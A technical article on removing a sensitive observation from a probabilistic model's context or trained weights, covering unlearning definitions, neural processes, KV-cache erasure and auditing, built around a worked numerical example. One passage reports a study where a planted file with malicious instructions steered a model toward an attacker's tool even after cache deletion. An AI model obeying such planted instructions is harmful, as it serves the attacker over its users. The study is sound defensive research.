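# Removing observations from a model's context and from its trained weights

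## Observations held as inputs and observations held in weights

A laboratory can give its experimental results to a probabilistic model, a program that takes in observations and returns probabilities for questions about experiments nobody has run yet. Suppose the model has received a hazardous result, such as a measurement showing that a small change makes a pathogen much more dangerous, and the laboratory's safety officer wants to remove it. The officer can easily delete the file, but the effect on the model's answers depends on whether the model holds the result as an input or in its weights.

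Some models read their observations each time they make a prediction, so an operator can remove one by leaving it out of the input. Others are trained on the observations. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers fit the data, and afterwards the model works from the weights alone. As Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, such a model keeps the information in its training data even after the operator has deleted the data from every database. Machine unlearning is the field that tries to remove that information from the model. The term goes back to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, and much of the early work was done with privacy law in mind, especially the European "right to be forgotten". Removing a hazardous result is a similar technical problem, but the danger lies in what the result reveals about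 the world, and other records may reveal it too.

### The posterior, and a running example

Both kinds of model approximate the same calculation, which can be done by hand in a small case. Suppose a laboratory is studying an unknown effect, a single number $\theta$. Before any experiment, it describes its uncertainty about $\theta$ with a prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written $N(0,1)$. Each experiment returns $\theta$ plus random noise of variance 1. The laboratory gets four results, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 2.6, the last of which is sensitive.

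The posterior is the set of probabilities that a Bayesian reasoner gives to the hypotheses after taking the observations into account. Each hypothesis gets a weight proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigned to the data:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\prod_i p(y_i \mid \theta),$$

where $D$ is the dataset and the $y_i$ are the results in it. With a normal prior and normal noise this works out very simply. Precision, which is one divided by the variance, adds up: the prior contributes 1 and each result contributes 1, for a total of 5, so the posterior variance is 1/5 = 0.2. The posterior mean is the sum of the results divided by that same total, 3.0/5 = 0.6. Without the sensitive result the sum is 0.4 and the total precision is 4, which gives a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.25.

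Laboratories mostly want predictions rather than a distribution over hypotheses. The posterior predictive supplies them. It is the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$, averaged over all hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

For the next measurement in the example, the averaging simply adds the noise variance of 1 to the posterior variance.

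| | With the 2.6 | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean of the effect | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Posterior variance | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Chance that the effect exceeds 1 | 18.6% | 3.6% |
| Chance that the next measurement exceeds 2 | 10.1% | 4.5% |

Any removal method should turn the left column into the right one, including the variance, which is easy to overlook. A method that moved the mean to 0.1 but left the variance at 0.2 would put the chance of an effect above 1 at 2.2% instead of 3.6%. The model would be more confident than three results justify, and anyone who knew the prior and the noise could work out from the variance that there had been a fourth result.

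### Two senses of amortization

In most real problems, such as those where the hypotheses are scientific theories or simulator settings, the integral has no closed form. Standard approximations draw long series of random samples from the posterior and start over for each new dataset. Amortized inference instead trains a network once, and the network then returns approximate posterior answers quickly. The review *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) explains that the word comes from accounting, where it means writing off an asset's initial cost over time. One of the review's examples is a NASA satellite that takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day, each of which needs its own Bayesian estimate of carbon dioxide. For parameter estimates in general, the review puts the typical speed-up from a trained network at a hundredfold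 or more.

*Generative Flow Networks* (2025) describes how amortization replaces a separate optimisation for each observation $x$ with a single set of network parameters. The network takes any $x$ as input and returns a distribution over the hidden quantities that could explain it.

So far this leaves open what changes from one use of the network to the next, and for removal that is what matters. In the running example, one could write either of two programs to answer the query "how likely is it that the effect exceeds $t$?" One of them takes the observations as an argument:

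$$f(t, C) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{n+1}\left(t - \frac{S}{n+1}\right)\right).$$

Here $C$ is the context set, meaning the observations that go in as input at prediction time, $n$ is how many there are, $S$ is their sum, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other program takes only the query:

$$q(t) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t - 0.6}{\sqrt{0.2}}\right).$$

The two programs agree on every query for the laboratory's four results. But $f$ works equally well for three results, or for another laboratory's forty, while $q$ is right only for this dataset. The 2.6 helped determine the constants 0.6 and 0.2, but nobody could find it by inspecting them, because any four results that add up to 3.0 produce the same constants. Someone who had kept a note of the 2.6 could still work backwards to the correct answer. There is generally no such calculation for a neural network with millions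 of weights.

A network of the form $f(\text{query}, \text{context set})$ is amortized over datasets, meaning that the same weights work for any dataset. A network of the form $q(\text{query})$ is amortized over queries, and training fits it to one fixed dataset $D$, which is then held in the weights. An observation is absorbed if it has influenced the weights through training. *Possibilistic Radial Transport for Approximate IM Inference* (2026) describes the same choice for a statistical sampler, which can learn a map $T_z(u)$ for fixed data $z$ or a map $T(u,z)$ that takes the data as an input. The reusable map takes more computation to train because it needs examples from many datasets, and with a fixed amount of computation, a wider range of datasets leaves fewer useful examples for each. Papers use these terms differently. In *Foundation Posteriors for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*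 (2022), amortizing over queries includes reuse on new observed values, so the phrase alone does not establish whether a system holds its data in its inputs or its weights.

Prior-fitted networks are an example of amortization over datasets. *Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes them as small transformers (the network type behind language models) that take a small dataset and a test point and return a posterior distribution for that point. Neural processes, a related family, also take the dataset as an input.

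*Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues, 2015) gives a clear example of amortization over queries. Its method uses one fixed dataset and samples many settings of a "teacher" network's weights from the approximate posterior. Averaging the teachers' predictions approximates the posterior predictive but is slow and takes a lot of memory, so the method trains a single "student" network to reproduce the averaged probabilities over a range of inputs. On a toy problem with 20 data points, the teachers had 40,000 parameters in total and came within 0.007 of the reference answer on a standard measure of mismatch between distributions, where zero means perfect agreement. A student with 140 parameters came within 0.009, compared with 0.246 for a network trained in the usual way. On a benchmark of handwritten digits, the student misclassified 1.307% of test images and the teachers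 1.271%.

The compression loses little accuracy, but it makes an observation harder to remove. The student trains on random points, or slightly perturbed copies of the original inputs, labeled with the teachers' probabilities rather than the original labels. A result in the original dataset therefore affects the student only through small shifts in the teachers' predictions at all those points, so it can't be removed by deleting a single row of the student's training data. The straightforward remedy is to sample new teachers using the remaining data and train a new student on their predictions.

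Most real systems hold observations in both places. A language model has absorbed its training corpus and also reads a prompt. In *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024) use this contrast, since worked examples in the prompt can adapt a model to a task without changing its weights. If the laboratory's 2.6 appears in both the corpus and the prompt, cutting it from the prompt leaves the absorbed copy in place. Limited capacity is a large part of why designers do not keep everything in the input. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) sort learning systems by how they take in task data, and find that most methods scale poorly to large datasets because they can process only a limited amount of data at prediction time.

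*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Scientist AI, a non-agentic system meant to explain observations and answer questions with probabilities instead of acting in the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version whose predictor approximates the posterior for one fixed dataset, so it appears to be amortized over queries.

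### Removing, forgetting and sealing

The safety officer is asking for exact removal, which means producing the same model, or the same distribution over models, as if the observation had never been used. This fully meets the standard goal that *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) credits to Cao and Yang, an updated model whose output distribution matches that of a model trained from scratch without the deleted data. The definition refers to distributions because training is random. Two runs on identical data start from different random weights and take the examples in a different order, so they end up with slightly different models.

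Definitions of removal differ on whether the updated model must match a retrained model in its predictions or in its weights. Mercuri and colleagues require that, for every dataset, every subset to remove and every input, the two models' predictions follow the same distribution. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) apply the requirement to the weights themselves, which is stricter. For a hazardous result, the stricter version seems right wherever outsiders might obtain the weights, since they could then do much more than query the model.

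Retraining from scratch on the remaining data trivially satisfies both definitions, but it requires a full training run. For a context set, exact removal can take very little computation, because it may only require running $f$ again without the 2.6. Muresanu and colleagues point out that if software chose the context set by comparing all the available examples, the deleted example may have affected which others were chosen. Exact removal then requires choosing the context set again.

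Approximate unlearning edits the trained weights so that they resemble the result of exact removal, without a guarantee that they match it. Some methods come with a proven bound on the difference. In the usual form, with $U$ for the edited model, $R$ for the retrained one and $S$ for any set of possible models,

$$\Pr[U \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with $U$ and $R$ exchanged. Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$. If retraining yields a model with some property 10% of the time, the edited model then has that property between about 9.0% and 11.1% of the time. Other methods offer only test results. Yoon and colleagues consider exact unlearning rarely attainable for large models, which is why most of the literature settles for some approximation.

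They also argue that much of what is called unlearning in language models is something else, such as training a model to refuse a question or filtering its output. A model that refuses every such question can score perfectly on a test that only checks whether the sensitive answer comes out, yet behave quite unlike a retrained model. In the running example, pushing the estimate down to −0.5 would likewise hide the 2.6 thoroughly, but it would be wrong because three honest results support 0.1.

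Exact removal, however, takes away only what the observation contributed. A retrained model may still predict a deleted example correctly if similar examples remain. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call this kind of removal "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. Yoon and colleagues want nearly the reverse, with "unlearning" reserved for the deletion of specified data, so the word is now ambiguous unless defined.

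Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) measured how strong this can be in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*. They built synthetic datasets containing families of closely related records, deleted one record and retrained exactly. When the deleted record had no relatives, the median error in predicting it was 0.326, as a fraction of the model's ordinary test error. With one relative left in the data, it fell to 0.041. A laboratory that repeats its experiments faces much the same problem. If it had run the sensitive experiment twice, getting 2.6 and 2.5, and removed only the 2.6, the exact answer from the remaining results would be 2.9/5 = 0.58, and most of the hazard would remain.

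Forgetting, the more demanding aim, means removing a result so that no query can use it. Exact removal achieves this when nothing else in the system implies the result, as with the original four measurements, but not when a replicate or a close relative remains. With sealing, the laboratory keeps the result but lets only authorised queries use it, perhaps because its biosafety staff need the number to plan a defence. In the running example, a working seal gives those staff a posterior mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.2, and gives everyone else 0.1 and 0.25, however they phrase the question.

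## Dropping an observation from a context set, step by step

The program $f$, which takes the laboratory's results as an argument, came from a formula derived by hand. A neural process learns such a program through training. *Conditional Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple version. This version processes each observation separately until a single averaging step, so removing one takes a line of arithmetic. Other designs mix the observations earlier, so removing one takes more computation.

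### One encoding per observation

A conditional neural process makes a prediction in three steps. A network $h$, the encoder, turns each observation (an input $x_i$ and its result $y_i$) into a list of numbers, the vector $r_i$. The program averages the $n$ vectors into one vector $r$ of the same length. A second network $g$, the decoder, takes $r$ and a query $x$ and returns a mean and a variance for the answer:

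$$r_i = h(x_i, y_i), \qquad r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i, \qquad (\mu, \sigma^2) = g(x, r).$$

In an experiment on curves, Garnelo and colleagues used a three-layer encoder that produced vectors of 128 numbers, and a five-layer decoder. At each training step they drew a new random curve, used some of its points as the context set, and adjusted both networks to raise the probability of target points on the same curve, so the weights hold general regularities of such curves. The weights don't change when the laboratory later supplies its own four results, so those results can affect the prediction only through $r$.

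Because $r$ is an average, $nr$ is the sum of all the encodings. Subtracting the unwanted $r_i$ and dividing by the number that remain gives the average the program would have computed without it:

$$r' = \frac{nr - r_i}{n-1}.$$

Garnelo and colleagues point out that adding an observation takes a fixed amount of work however many came before. The deletion rule reverses that update, so it also takes a fixed amount of work. The rule requires $r_i$, so the operator must compute it before deleting the file. Alternatively, the operator can average the remaining encodings again, which takes longer but needs nothing from the deleted result. If the context set held only one observation, the rule divides by zero, and the designer has to specify what the decoder receives for an empty set.

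The running example takes this form if the encoder is $h(y) = (y, 1)$ and the program adds the encodings instead of averaging them. The four results add up to $(3.0, 4)$, where the first number is their total and the second is how many there are. The decoder divides the total by the count plus one (for the prior) to get the posterior mean of 0.6, and takes one over the same denominator for the variance of 0.2. With a sum, deletion is plain subtraction:

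$$(3.0, 4) - (2.6, 1) = (0.4, 3).$$

The same decoder now returns a mean of 0.4/4 = 0.1 and a variance of 0.25, just as it would if the laboratory had never run the fourth experiment. The operator should also discard the old sum, because anyone with both sums could subtract one from the other and recover the 2.6.

Averaging the encodings in this example would lose the count. The four encodings average to $(0.75, 1)$, and the second number is 1 for a dataset of any size. Forty results with the same average would produce the same vector, so the decoder would have to return the same prediction for both datasets. But forty results justify a posterior mean of 0.73 and a variance of 0.024, and put the chance of an effect above 1 at about 4%, compared with 18.6% for four. Averaging is still the typical choice according to *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* (2026),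 and in the curve experiments the predicted uncertainty did shrink as the context grew. That is probably because the points lay at different places along the curve, so the average could reflect how much of it they covered. Repeated measurements of a single quantity don't provide that information. A designer can restore the count by adding the encodings instead of averaging them, or by passing $n$ to the decoder separately. The deletion rule gives the right average even without the count, but predictions are worse both before and after deletion.

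In the variant from *Neural Processes* (2018), the average sets the mean and spread of a distribution, and the program draws a random vector $z$ from that distribution and passes it to the decoder. A $z$ drawn before the deletion still depends on the deleted result, so the operator also has to draw a new one using $r'$.

### Observations encoded together

Averaging gives every observation the same weight whatever the query is. Attentive neural processes use attention instead, which gives more weight to the observations most relevant to the query. With weights $a_j$ that add up to 1 and a value vector $v_j$ for each observation, the output is $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) works out what happens when one item disappears and the remaining weights scale up to fill the gap. Leaving out a tiny constant that guards against division by zero, the new output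 is

$$o' = \frac{o - a_i v_i}{1 - a_i}.$$

With equal weights, $a_i = 1/n$, this is the deletion rule again. It gives the right answer for a whole network only if each $v_j$ depends on its own observation alone.

Transformer neural processes and most prior-fitted networks do not meet that condition. Their layers compute each context item's vector partly from the other items, so after one layer the vector for the 0.3 already depends on the 2.6. In a crude version of the running example, suppose that one layer replaces each result with the midpoint between itself and the average of all four, which is 0.75. The results become 0.475, 0.325, 0.525 and 1.675, which still add up to 3.0. Removing only the last leaves a total of 1.325 and a count of 3, so the decoder returns 1.325/4 = 0.33. To get the correct answer, 0.1, the program has to average the three remaining original results and compute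 the midpoints again.

A real network stacks many such layers, with weights that depend on the data, so the reliable way to drop an observation is to run the whole remaining context through the network again. The computation grows with the square of the number of observations. For a thousand observations, each layer computes about a million pairwise weights, which is still a tiny amount of computation compared with a training run.

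*Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) uses causal masking to reduce the computation needed to add observations. Causal masking puts the observations in a sequence and lets each one draw only on those before it, so adding an observation at the end leaves the existing vectors unchanged. When an observation is deleted, the vectors before it stay valid, but those after it must be recomputed. However, predictions can depend on the order of the observations, whereas a Bayesian posterior for independent measurements does not.

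### A language model's stored attention states

Most language models use causal masking, and the software that runs them saves two vectors that each attention layer computes for every token (a word or part of a word). The key helps determine how much weight the token gets in computations for later tokens, and the value is the information those computations use from it. The saved vectors make up the key-value cache, without which the software would have to process the whole prompt again for each new token of the answer.

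Suppose a prompt consists of some text $p$, then the hazardous result $e$, then more text $s$. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context erasing" for making the model behave as if $e$ had never appeared. The model computed the cache entries for $p$ before it reached $e$, but the entries for $s$ could depend on $e$. Exact erasing therefore keeps the cache for $p$ and recomputes all of $s$. The attention work grows in proportion to $|s|(|p|+|s|)$, where the bars denote length in tokens, so removing a one-line result near the start of a long prompt can take nearly as much computation as processing the prompt again.

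Some serving software already accounts for this. The cache manager in *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) marks everything after a removed message as expired. *Leyline* (2026) lets the operator choose how to remove entries. The default mode cuts them out and corrects the positions of later ones, which is fast but leaves the old content's influence in place. Another mode, meant for redaction and legally required deletion, recomputes the later text.

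An experiment by Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, helps explain why the later entries matter so much. The prompt contained a rule, such as that an agent may cancel an order only if its status is pending, and a field giving the status. Li changed the status and refreshed only the field's own cache entries. On Llama-3.1-8B, this recovered −0.028 of the change in decision that a clean run produced, effectively none, while recomputing everything after the field recovered all of it. The model had already computed the decision while processing the prompt, and the result was stored in the entries of later tokens, often punctuation marks and line breaks. Copying over the eight most influential positions transferred 74% to 79% of the decision, while copying eight random ones transferred at most 3.5%.

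However, refreshing the field alone was enough in an 8-billion-parameter model when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, apparently because the reasoning drew on the field again. This helps little after a deletion, because there is no corrected field to go back to.

### How much of a deleted passage survives

Several groups measured the residue in 2026. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, gave five models long prompts containing two numbers under the same label, deleted one, and asked for the numbers that remained. They compared two methods, one that deletes the entries and corrects the positions, and one that recomputes everything after the deletion. The table gives the share of 96 cases answered correctly.

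| Model | Entries deleted, positions corrected | Later text recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0% | 100% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 11.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 13.5% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 68.8% | 97.9% |

However, a wrong answer can come from damage to the cache rather than a leak. In a similar test by Li and colleagues, simple deletion scored between 0% and 3% on Llama-3.1-8B, but when they inspected failures by hand, they often found the surviving number alongside unrelated ones. The low score partly reflects damage the edit had done to the cache.

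Yu and colleagues' other tests come closer to measuring leaks. In one, they inserted a file with malicious instructions to pick a particular wrong tool, then deleted the file's cache entries. The model still chose the attacker's tool in about 53 of 100 test cases. They also inserted misleading passages into long documents and asked 822 questions. After simple deletion, the model got 40% wrong, and about half of those errors followed the deleted passage. These are rates for hard cases, because the way the tests were built favoured insertions that had misled the model. When the inserted passages were only irrelevant, simple deletion lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points compared with a fresh run.

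A hazardous result matters because it changes answers, so it is more like the malicious file than the irrelevant passage. Cai and Cai (2026) isolated this kind of influence in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*. One line of their prompt stated whether register S was online or offline, and a later line stated only that register M mirrored S. After the model processed both lines, they left out the cache entries for the first and asked about M. They ran each case twice, changing only the value in the omitted line. In a replication with 256 such pairs on Qwen3-8B, the omitted line affected the answer in 131 pairs. The answers followed the omitted value in 130 of those and went the opposite way in none.

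The models' answers revealed less than the cache contained. Cai and Cai also trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the cache entries of the later line. Across sixteen wordings and four models, the probe recovered the omitted state 99% to 100% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 39% to 98% of the time. Three-digit numbers, which hold more information, never appeared in the answers, though traces of them remained in the cache. In 1,269 cases from real dialogues, Cai and Cai found no detectable trace of the withheld value. For the laboratory, this suggests that a conclusion such as "the effect exceeds the danger threshold" would be more likely to remain after deletion than the 2.6 itself, and that test questions could miss it.

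Residue can even reach text that the model processes after the deletion. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained models to summarise each block of their reasoning, then deleted the block's cache entries. The researchers hid a random five-digit passcode in one block and trained a probe on the cache entries of a later summary, computed after that block was deleted. The probe recovered 26.7% of the digits in Qwen3-8B and 23.0% in Qwen3-32B, compared with 10% for guessing. The same probe did no better than chance on a summary from before the passcode, so the signal must have passed through the summary in between.

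In *MEMENTO*, the residue is an advantage. When Kontonis and colleagues recomputed the summaries' entries without the original blocks, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition dropped from 66.1% to 50.8%. An engineer optimising such a system therefore has a good reason to keep the residue, even though a safety officer would want it removed.

Two methods are designed to avoid full recomputation. Yu and colleagues recompute only the stretches of later text most relevant to the next question. Recomputing 2% of the later text brought accuracy to between 89.6% and 100% in the test with two numbers. Li and colleagues train a small add-on that writes replacement entries over the deleted span to counteract its influence. With the add-on, the model scored almost perfectly in their test with numbers but still followed the malicious file in 14 of 100 cases. Both methods are approximate unlearning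 applied to a cache, and neither group claims more than that. Yu and colleagues warn that a repaired cache may retain deleted information and shouldn't be used to remove confidential data.

The saving is also small for documents of ordinary length. In the tests with irrelevant passages, Llama-3.3-70B took an average of 0.77 seconds to rebuild the cache and answer, and 0.38 seconds with simple deletion. That difference might matter to a busy commercial service, but not to a laboratory removing a hazardous result. A laboratory that expects to remove some results later can also put them at the end of the prompt, where little or no text follows them. Li describes this as the usual workaround for details that change often.

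### Compressed states and separately encoded documents

Recurrent networks go through their inputs in order and keep a single state of fixed size, which they update at every step:

$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, y_t).$$

The running total $(3.0, 4)$ is a state of this kind, and subtraction works on it only because the update is addition. Suppose instead that the state were the largest result so far. After the laboratory's four results it would be 2.6. Without the sensitive one it should be 0.3, but the state doesn't record the 0.3, so no edit to the state alone can recover it. A trained recurrent network combines its inputs in ways much harder to trace, and has no separate entry for each observation. The operator can start again from the beginning, or restore a copy of the state saved just before the unwanted observation and replay the later ones. Saving copies often reduces the computation this takes,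 but the operator must also delete every copy saved after the unwanted observation.

Other designs make removal easier by encoding each document separately. Li and colleagues describe several caching systems that do this and combine the documents' cache entries when a question arrives. An operator can then drop a document by leaving out its entries, much as in a conditional neural process. Each document must be encoded entirely on its own, because its entries can otherwise retain information from the text before it. While building *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a testbed for reusing caches, its developers put names in front of a document, saved only the document's part of the cache, and found that the model could sometimes reproduce the names when it reused that part. They responded by encoding every document with nothing before it.

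The drawback of separate encoding is that each document's encoding can't reflect the others. If one report gives a measurement and another explains that the instrument was faulty, the model can connect them only when it answers. Some systems compensate by recomputing part of the combined cache so that the documents can influence one another. The recomputed entries then depend on every document present, so after a deletion the operator has to discard them and repeat the recomputation from the separately saved originals.

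### What is exact, and how an auditor can check it

For all these designs, the guarantee has the same form. Write $F_w(q, C)$ for the output of a network with weights $w$, given a query $q$ and a context set $C$. Removal of an observation $i$ is exact if, for every query, the system's output afterwards equals

$$F_w(q, C \setminus \{i\}),$$

which is what the same weights produce from an input that never contained $i$. If the system answers by random sampling, the two probability distributions have to match, not the individual samples.

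The equation holds the weights fixed, so it does not cover a copy of the 2.6 that the weights absorbed during training. It also does not imply that the output approximates the posterior well, or that $C$ is free of notes someone wrote using the deleted result.

Because of rounding, a computer can get slightly different totals when it adds the same numbers in a different order, so $nr - r_i$ may differ in the last digits from a sum that never included $r_i$. The same happens in a language model. Yu and colleagues compared recomputing the text after a deletion with rebuilding the whole cache, which should be mathematically equivalent. On Qwen3-30B-A3B the scores were 95.8% and 99.0%, a difference of three cases in 96. An operator who wants identical digits should start from an empty cache and run the same software on the same hardware.

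The guarantee refers only to inputs and fixed weights, so an outsider can check it. For each prediction, the operator would log which version of the weights produced it, the ordered list of context items, the query, any random seed, and the output. If software chose the context items, the log also needs the pool that it chose from. An auditor can then make two checks:

- Inspect the list for the hazardous result. This means searching the contents as well as the file names, since the 2.6 could also appear in a summary table or an earlier answer.
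- Run the listed inputs again from an empty cache and compare the output with the logged one, allowing for rounding. In the midpoint example, a log listing only 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 next to a posterior mean of 0.33 would fail immediately, because the replay returns 0.1.

Comparing answers might still miss residue that a probe could find, as in the experiments by Cai and Cai, so the auditor can check the cache directly. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) found that cache entries in six models could be reconstructed with zero error from the vectors passing between layers, so the entries carry no independent information. Those vectors depend only on the weights and the input tokens. The auditor can therefore compute a clean cache from the logged inputs and compare it with the one in use, entry by entry. If the two differ by more than rounding error, something outside the log influenced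 the cache.

The log should not reveal the hazardous result. Operators often record a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, instead of the file's contents. But if the file contains only a number like 2.6, it is easy to recover from its hash by trying every plausible number, so a random identifier is safer. The auditor also needs some assurance that the log is complete, for example by submitting queries and checking that they appear in it. With those precautions, the safety officer can show that a particular prediction did not use the result as an input. There is no comparable list for an observation absorbed into the weights, because the weights do not record which observations shaped them.

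## Whether the remaining predictions match a posterior that never saw the result

The safety officer also wants to know whether the new prediction is the one a Bayesian would reach from the other three results. Replaying the network isn't enough to determine this, because it depends on how the weights were trained and whether that training included the 2.6.

### The training objective of prior-fitted networks

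Prior-fitted networks have a good claim to approximating the posterior, because their training objective aims directly at it. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced the method, which requires only a simulator that can generate datasets from the prior. In the running example, a training step would go like this:

1. The simulator draws an effect $\theta$ from $N(0,1)$ and generates a few noisy results from it.
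2. The training program hides one result and gives the network the others as a context set.
3. The network returns a probability distribution for the hidden result.
4. The program computes the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density the network gave to the hidden result, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

The program repeats this with a new effect and a new dataset each time, often millions of times.

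To see why this leads to the posterior predictive, consider all the simulated datasets whose visible results are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. The effects behind these datasets differ, and each effect occurs in proportion to its posterior probability given those three results. The hidden results therefore follow the posterior predictive $p$, which here is a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and variance 1.25. If the network answers with a distribution $q$, its average log loss on these datasets is

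$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[-\log q(y)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the hidden result is and does not depend on $q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ measures the mismatch between $p$ and $q$. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when $q = p$. The same argument applies to every other context set the simulator can produce, with or without the 2.6. A network that reached the minimum would therefore predict the correct distribution both before and after a deletion.

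Müller and colleagues tested this on Gaussian processes, a family of random curves whose posterior predictive has an exact formula. The network's means and confidence intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones and got closer as the network trained on more simulated datasets.

### Where the approximation falls short

In practice training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and some errors that would matter to a safety officer change the loss very little. In the example above, the entropy is about 1.53. If the network put the mean at 0.2 instead of 0.1, the loss would rise by only 0.004, but the predicted chance that the next measurement exceeds 2 would rise from 4.5% to 5.4%.

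The loss is also an average over the prior, so rare datasets contribute little to it. Among simulated datasets that start with the laboratory's three ordinary results, only about 1.3% have a fourth result of 2.6 or more. Training therefore includes far more contexts like the one left after the deletion, and the network's prediction there is probably more accurate than its prediction before the deletion. The approximation also gets worse on harder problems. In experiments with a small transformer, *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that Bayesian predictions became harder to approximate as the data had more dimensions and the prior had more components.

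A wrong prior causes a different error, which more training can't fix. Suppose the simulator uses a noise variance of 1 but the laboratory's instrument has a variance of 4. After the deletion, a perfectly trained network would still put the chance of an effect above 1 at 3.6%, when the correct figure would be 10.6%. More data doesn't always help either. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) shows that, under suitable conditions, the posterior predictive converges to the closest approximation to the truth that the prior allows, which may not be very close.

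The "closest" hypothesis may also predict results badly. In many popular simulators, one random mechanism generates both an experiment's inputs and its result, so the inputs are themselves evidence about the mechanism. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues prove in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) that if such a prior is wrong, the posterior can settle on a hypothesis that explains the inputs well but predicts the results badly. In theory the loss of accuracy has no upper limit, though they do not yet know how much it affects networks in real use. A laboratory has some reason to worry, because its scientists choose their inputs deliberately, while the network treats them as if the simulated mechanism had produced them.

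But none of these errors is a leak. Unless the 2.6 influenced the weights, the network would give the same slightly wrong answer if the deleted result had been −5.

### How far one observation can move the answer

Nagler's analysis also gives a way to think about how much a deletion should change. It starts from a condition on sensitivity. Take two datasets of size $n$ that differ in a single observation, and suppose that for large $n$ the network's predictions for them satisfy

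$$|q(y \mid x, D_n) - q(y \mid x, D_n')| \le L n^{-\alpha}$$

for some constants $L$ and $\alpha > 0$. Nagler proves that the prediction then stays, with high probability, within a distance of order $n^{1/2-\alpha}$ from its average over datasets. If $\alpha$ is greater than 1/2, the variance due to the particular sample disappears as the dataset grows. For a one-layer transformer with bounded inputs and weights, the distance is of order $n^{-1/2}$ whatever the weights are, because attention spreads over more and more observations.

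The condition concerns replacing an observation rather than removing one, but removal behaves similarly in the running example. If $m$ is the posterior mean with all $n$ results, deleting a result $y$ lowers the mean by

$$\frac{y - m}{n}.$$

For the 2.6, this is (2.6 − 0.6)/4 = 0.5. If the laboratory had a thousand results and a posterior mean of 0.1, deleting a 2.6 would lower the mean by only 0.0025. A real network's approximation error could easily be larger than that, so an auditor who looked only at the answers might be unable to tell whether anyone had deleted the result.

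A single result can still matter in a large dataset. Nagler also shows that a predictor can eliminate its bias across a rich set of problems only if, in the limit, it relies on observations close to the query. Suppose a program estimates the chance that a mutation is dangerous from the share of dangerous outcomes among similar mutations. If only five of its thousand observations are similar enough, and one of the five is dangerous, deleting that one changes the estimate from 20% to 0%. A hazardous result may well be one of very few measurements of similar cases.

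To test the theory, Nagler generated 500 datasets from a known rule and ran them through TabPFN, a widely used prior-fitted network for tables. The variance fell in proportion to $1/n$, as predicted. The bias fell until the datasets had about 1,000 rows, roughly the largest size TabPFN was trained on, then levelled off, and deleting a row does not reduce the bias that remains.

### Whether language models predict as a Bayesian would

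Language models learn from text rather than from a simulator with a known prior, so nobody can write down the posterior they should match. Researchers instead test for properties that every Bayesian predictor should have. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses the martingale property. Suppose the laboratory has its three ordinary results, draws an imaginary fourth from the model's own prediction, and adds it to the context. Any one draw will change the next prediction, but the average over many draws should stay the same, since the model has received no new information. In the running example, the imaginary results average 0.1, and the updated posterior mean averages (0.4 + 0.1)/5 = 0.1.

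Falck and colleagues gave several models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, sequences of coin flips, normally distributed numbers, or short patient records, and compared the models' continuations with those of a reference Bayesian model. After 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the reference model's 95% interval for 25 further flips but left it more often when they continued for 100. With normally distributed numbers, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated on the patient records.

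These models are now several generations old, and the martingale check has a limitation. Kobialka and colleagues computed exact Bayesian predictions without a network and found that they can drift in this check if the prior links inputs to results. This limitation doesn't apply to the tests with coin flips and normally distributed numbers, which have no inputs.

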